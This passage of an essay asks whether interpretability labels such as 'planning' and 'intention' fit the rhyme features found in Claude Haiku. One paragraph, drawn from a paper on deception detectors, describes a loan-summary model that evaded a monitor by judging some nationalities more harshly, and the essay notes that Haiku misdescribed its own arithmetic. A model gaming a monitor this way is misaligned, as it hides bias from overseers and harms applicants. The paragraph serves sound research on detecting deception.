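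This is persuasive as a claim about what interpretability needs, but even a large collection of behaviour can't rule out Block's machine, whose table could cover every context the researchers tried. The researchers don't reject work on mechanisms, and behavioural and mechanistic evidence can be combined. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They compare an agent's moves towards a goal on a grid with the best possible moves, and also analyse the model's internal representations.

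### Is a planned rhyme an intention?

"Plan" suggests an intention, which is more than a wish or an expectation. Michael Bratman's 1987 account of intention is a useful standard. I may want both to eat cake and to lose weight, but if I intend to eat cake, I have settled the matter. I then have to work out how to get some, and I don't reopen the question without a good reason, even though I could.

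Williams compared features in language models with five marks of intention, partly taken from Bratman. One of his two test cases was the "rabbit" feature. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, he calls the results a mixed bag.

The evidence is weakest for settling what to do. Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline, although only one could end the line. Williams argues, by Friedman and Duede's account, that an ending the model doesn't choose can still influence what it writes, which is unlike a commitment to one option. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people often keep a second plan in mind and carry out the first in a way that leaves the second open.

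The reply shows that having two candidates doesn't rule out an intention, since a person with a fallback has still decided what to try first. But it doesn't show that the model has an intention. In Haiku, the two words might have been competing until one won, as two desires can. The switch to "habit" after the researchers suppressed "rabbit" fits either account. To tell which is right, we would need to know when "habit" stops affecting the next word in the line Haiku writes without intervention, and the published results don't report that.

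**Guiding the choice of means** is the mark with the best support. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and injecting a different ending led Haiku to build a different line. A means has to suit the circumstances as well as the end, and the successful lines also fitted each poem's subject. In the open models, the evidence supports at most a weak preparation for the rhyme.

None of the couplet experiments tested whether the plan **resists reconsideration**. The state at the newline stays the same while the model writes the rest of the line, but only because a transformer can't revise its states at earlier positions, so this doesn't show that the model still intends to act on the plan. A better test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the model finds another way to end on "rabbit" or gives it up.

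An intention should withstand a minor obstacle but give way when it no longer serves its purpose. In Hanna and Ameisen's arithmetic task, the plan didn't survive such an obstacle, because the larger Qwen-3 models tended to change the number to fit the verb they were given. The unrhymed "green" line has the opposite problem, since Haiku kept its ending despite good reason to change it.

The remaining marks in the table come from Williams, except for tracking success, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes in its summary of Bratman's account.

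| Mark | An ordinary example | Evidence from planned rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching into the future | Intending to retire in your sixties | Shown, but only as far as the end of a line |
| Leaving details open | Intending to get a well-paid job of some kind | Shown to some extent, since Haiku reached the same word through very different lines |
| Ruling out conflicting intentions | Not planning to leave town on the day of a lunch | Not shown, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together |
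| Tracking success | Noticing that an attempt has failed | Not tested directly, though Haiku let an unrhymed "green" stand |

Williams also asks whether the feature has the right function. If I believe there is beer in the fridge, my belief should change to fit the fridge, whereas if I intend to put some there, I should change the fridge to fit my intention. The "rabbit" feature seems to work like an intention, because it makes the model write the word. But in its first stage of training, a model only predicts the next word of texts that people wrote. During that stage, the "rabbit" feature at the newline would have been useful as a forecast of how the poet would end the line, and that forecast would also have helped the model predict "like".

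When the model later writes a poem itself, the same forecast can bring about the word it predicts. In a weak sense of function, this is enough to give the feature the function of an intention, because it now directs the output. In a stronger sense, a thing's function is what it was selected for, as hearts were selected for pumping blood. The "rabbit" feature would then have the function of an intention only if training had favoured it for producing good endings. This is possible for Haiku, because some later stages of training reward models for text they generate, but nobody has traced its rhyme features to those stages.

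Reward may not be enough to produce an intention either. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that philosophers generally distinguish intentions from mere objectives. It expresses doubt that training a chatbot to produce highly rated replies commits it to any specific outcome. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have them.

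The planned rhyme doesn't refute this. A person could intend to end a line with "rabbit" without intending to mean anything by the word, for example when writing in a language they don't understand. The planned rhyme does count against the claim that nothing in a language model resembles an intention. In the abstract of *Intention-like representations in language models?*, listed on PhilPeople, Williams concludes that some of the models' representations are like intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

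## Or does the mental word only rename the mechanism?

Anyone who asks whether Haiku's "rabbit" features amount to an intention is relying on the names that researchers gave those features. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about programmers naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped it would have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and a blog post of that title, *wishful mnemonics* (2023), quotes one of his examples, in which a programmer calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". A programmer who uses this name assumes, without showing it, that the program understands something, and is the person most likely to be misled. McDermott's advice was to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding.

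*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples. Some early programs stored the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item called HAPPINESS to an item called STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second item G1073, the program no longer seems to know much about happiness, because neither item ever contained anything except its name.

### How a label could supply the plan

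Researchers named the "rabbit" features only after finding the activity in the model and looking at the texts that set it off. The activity would respond to the word "rabbit" whatever anyone called it, so the label isn't empty. The risk of only renaming the mechanism arises in the next step, when "rabbit" is relabeled a "planned word".

A sceptic could object that a circuit can't confirm the mental description, because the description is just another name for the circuit. Researchers start with a line whose ending they already know. They keep the features that contributed most to that ending, name them by reading sample texts, and group them by hand. Lindsey and colleagues describe their labels as very rough and their simplified diagrams as "subjectively determined". If a group is active before the line begins and contributes to its last word, the researchers call it a planned word. The diagram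 then shows a planned word leading to the rhyme, and the reader concludes that the model planned. On this view, the researchers added "planned" themselves, having found only that activity at one position affects the output at a later one, which happens constantly in any transformer.

The features that Hanna and Ameisen call planning features seem to support the sceptic, since they represent a word and also respond to it where no planning is involved. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last word of the prompt and either makes the expected word, or its start, more likely or has the expected word in five of the ten texts that activate it most. This rule doesn't mention planning, so an "accountant" feature could pass even if the model never used it to choose "an". Some of the models that did badly at choosing the article had such features too. Hanna and Ameisen call these nascent planning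 mechanisms, which sounds like a wishful mnemonic, although boosting the features did help the 4B and 8B models choose the right article.

This finding is less damaging than it looks. Someone who plans to buy a rabbit uses the same concept as someone who remembers seeing one. A thought belongs to a plan because of what it does. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning similarly requires both forward and backward effects. Labeling something a "planning feature" doesn't show that it has these effects, so they tested for them separately. For couplets, they concluded that the models hardly plan, despite using the label.

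The label "planning site" needs a similar check. Jacopin tested seven combinations of small models and transcoders on poems that stopped just before the rhyme. In every combination, injecting a rhyming word had an effect at only one position, at or next to the end of the prompt. This result alone doesn't show that the model settles on its rhyme there, because the last position is where an injection most easily affects the next word. When he injected random features, most also had their peak effect at the last position. This happened in all ten attempts with Gemma-2-2B, nine of ten with Llama-3.2-1B and six of ten with Qwen3-0.6B.

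In Gemma-2-2B, the chosen feature raised the probability of its word to 0.48, while no random feature raised the probability of its own word above four in a million. In Haiku, the newline is several words before the rhyme, so closeness to the output can't explain the effect there. Injecting random features at that newline would still help show how much of the effect depends on the word.

### Several explanations for one network

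The objection also has a technical form. Even if every label is reasonable, a different circuit with different labels might fit the same network equally well.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of three units, had learned to output 1 when exactly one input was 1, a function called XOR. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and accept either. These two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

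The researchers first used the strategy behind most circuit studies, which is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits, each a part of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its units as logical operations such as "and" and "or", which gives more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

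They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used activation patching on the network, made the matching change in the algorithm, and compared the two outputs. Their score is

interchange intervention accuracy = (replacements after which the outputs agree) ÷ (all replacements tried).

Replacing Texas with California is a causal test, like the one Méloux and colleagues used on a network that computes XOR. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with a perfect score. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so passing the test did not show which one the network used.

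Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are very different from language models. An XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little to test an explanation against. A language model can receive endlessly many prompts, and each could rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large models, but they want anyone who expects this to show why. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve it, since an explanation with one extra unit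 isn't obviously false.

One reply is that a unique explanation may not matter, as long as the explanation lets us predict and control the network. Another, specific to the couplet, is that "Haiku planned its rhyme" doesn't specify most of the wiring. It is true of any circuit in which an early state represents "rabbit", leads to that word, and shapes the words in between. Thousands of circuit diagrams could meet that description and differ in every other respect, so the description is less likely to be wrong than any one diagram. A circuit without such a state would cast doubt on the description if it fitted the evidence equally well. An obvious candidate is a circuit that stored only a sound at the newline, but the unrhymed "green" line counts against it.

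### When the translation does the work

To claim that a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a way to translate the network's internal numbers into the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this translation can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important conditions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that every output can still be reached from each layer. When a layer keeps the whole input, a powerful enough translation can compute the algorithm's steps by itself.

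They also showed this in practice with a task in which a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and gives the other one. With complicated translations, this algorithm perfectly fitted untrained language models, whose weights were random and which couldn't do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear translations, which here amount to rotating the model's internal state, the fit was poor at first and improved as the model learned.

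In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) see this as a stronger version of an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if we can match physical states to the steps of a program however we like, we can say that almost anything is running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the translation lets us control the network's output. But they deny that all of them are good explanations.

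For them, a good explanation has to predict what happens in new cases. They imagine a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces show the same relation, and so do two mismatched pairs. If the child succeeds by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should succeed with pairs of arrows too. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too general. Similarly, the complicated translations that Sutter and colleagues trained stopped working when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

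The main experiments on rhyme and Dallas are less exposed to this problem. Transcoder features and steering vectors each add a fixed direction to the model's state, so neither has the freedom that makes every algorithm fit. The transcoder was also trained to reproduce Haiku's own calculations, not to find planning in them. Replacing a whole internal state requires no translation or labels. When Ma and Rui did this at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme often changed, a result that doesn't depend on what they called that position.

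However, researchers who search only for features that are simple directions could miss a plan stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some concepts in such forms. Allowing more complicated translations might reveal the plan, but might also create a match that comes entirely from the translation rather than the model.

### One prediction, with and without "plans"

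To find out what the mental word adds, we can describe the carrot couplet twice.

Using the word "plans", we can say that before Haiku starts the second line, it plans to end on "rabbit", and it writes the line to lead up to that word.

The mechanism can be described using only features and positions. Features that respond to "rabbit" are active at the newline. They make "rabbit" more likely as the next token after "starving", and "like" more likely after "was".

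| Case | Prediction with "plans" | Prediction with features and positions only |
|---|---|---|
| A new poem | The model picks a fitting end word early and writes towards it | None, unless the new poem also involves "rabbit" |
| Another model | Some earlier state determines the ending and shapes the line | None, because the features belong to Haiku |
| Suppressing "rabbit" at the newline | A different line that leads to a different rhyme | "Rabbit" and "like" become less likely |
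| Injecting "green" at the newline | Unclear, since a planner might reject a word that doesn't rhyme | "Green" becomes more likely at the end, whether or not it rhymes |

For the original couplet, the two descriptions differ very little, and the sceptic is right that "plans" mostly restates what the features do. But the feature description has to be extended to cover a new poem. We could say that features for some rhyming word are active at the newline, and that they promote both that word and the words leading up to it, but this is just a longer way of saying that the model plans forward and backward.

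So "plans" names a kind of mechanism, but such a name can still be useful. A lock that takes a key and a lock with a keypad may have no parts in common. If we know that both are locks, we can expect each to keep a door shut until someone uses the right key or code, even if we don't know how either works. "Plans" is useful in the same way if the cases it groups together behave alike in ways we haven't already checked.

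Each description predicts the result of a different intervention better. If we suppress "rabbit", saying that Haiku "plans" leads us to expect a whole new line that makes sense and ends in another rhyme. The feature description doesn't, unless we also list the features that would produce a line about a habit. But the feature description better predicts the effect of injecting "green", because it gives no reason to expect Haiku to reject a word that doesn't rhyme. It can also include the strength of each link, which "plans" leaves out.

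The word "plans" yields a prediction about another model only because it is vague about position. But if replacing the state at the newline has no effect, we can always suggest that the plan is at another position, in another layer or in another form. With enough of this freedom, we could find a plan in almost any model, much as an unrestricted translation can find any algorithm in a network. The prediction is testable only if researchers decide beforehand where they will look and how large an effect they need.

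### What models share and what the word gets wrong

The circuits behind Haiku's "rabbit", Qwen-3 14B's "accountant" and Gemma-2-2B's "sort" share no features and look ahead by different distances. But in each case, a state for a later word helps to choose an earlier one, and removing that state changes the choice. The word "plans" describes this similarity, which a list of features would leave out.

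A model that plans in one task may not plan in another, so "the model planned this word" is a safer claim than "the model is a planner".

"Plans" also suggests that the model deliberates. A person who plans a rhyme might try "habit", think it dull and settle on "rabbit". Haiku had features for both words active at the newline, but nobody has reported a step in which it compares them. The word may also suggest awareness, since people can usually say what they are planning. But Haiku misdescribed how it adds, and it might also misdescribe how it chooses rhymes.

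Words for deception have the same problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes levels of deception that can look alike from outside. An opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play is harder to classify. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. The paper suggests watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, learned habit is the more likely explanation.

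Smith and colleagues' example from AI is a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have been deliberately concealing its reasons, or it might have learned a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex in such a narrow setting, but would want further experiments before deciding.

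We could test the couplet the same way as the dog. Suppose a user asks for a second line that doesn't mention an animal. If "rabbit" still dominates at the newline and the model writes towards it, the plan looks more like a reflex set off by the sound of "grab it". If "habit" replaces it before the line begins, the model is adjusting its plan to the request. Either result would meet the two-part definition of planning, so we can't tell from that definition alone how much of the ordinary meaning of "plans" applies.

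### Tests that a mere label would fail

A mental label does more than rename a mechanism if it helps us predict what will happen in a new case. The clearest success comes from the Haiku study's work on opposites. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found a group of features that they labelled "antonym". In all three languages, they replaced these with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Because the labels came from English, the French and Chinese results tested them on new cases. The swap needed about four times the features' normal activity, so it is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they matter in ordinary use.

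The injections into 25 randomly chosen poems partly meet this standard. They are good evidence that the labels "rabbit" and "green" are accurate, but weaker evidence for "plans", since they may have imposed endings on lines that the model would have improvised. Geiger and colleagues point to a better way to test the larger claim. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located the steps of an algorithm inside a model, which helped to predict how well it would do on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed. The equivalent for rhyme would be to use the model's state at the newline to predict which poems written without injections will end well.

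A useful word also needs fixed criteria that some models fail. Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions qualify, since the smallest Qwen-3 models failed them even when choosing between "a" and "an". The criteria of Nainani and colleagues also qualify, since they gave different results for poetry and code. Jacopin's small models supported only one of his three claims, the one about a single effective position. He also checked every active feature at the newline and found that features pointing towards the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. If "planning" were only a flattering name for a transformer's use of earlier positions, all of these models would have passed.

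The criteria for calling something a plan can still accidentally exclude plans that fail. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something: it carries information about the thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. A plan should likewise be able to fail. But researchers build an attribution graph by working backwards from the word the model wrote, which necessarily favours plans that succeeded. "Habit" in the carrot couplet is a rare example of a stored ending that the model didn't use. Researchers could correct for this bias by recording the strongest candidate ending at the newline in many ordinary poems, before the model writes the next line, and counting how often that line ends with a different word.

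The hardest requirement to meet is that the people labelling the features don't know the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before intervening, but they had already seen the poem and its graph. Hanna and Ameisen, like Jacopin, selected features by written rules, which leaves less room for researchers to see what they hope to find. But those rules still depended on a word or rhyme they had chosen in advance. No couplet study appears to have used labellers who hadn't seen the poem.

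McDermott's advice suggests a way to test this. Researchers could replace every name in a set of graphs with a code such as G0034, and have people label the features from sample texts alone, without knowing which poem or position each feature came from. Other people would then predict how each line changes when a given feature is suppressed. Half would see only the labels and links, and the other half would also read that the model plans its rhymes. If both groups predicted the new lines equally well, the word "plans" would have added nothing to the circuit.
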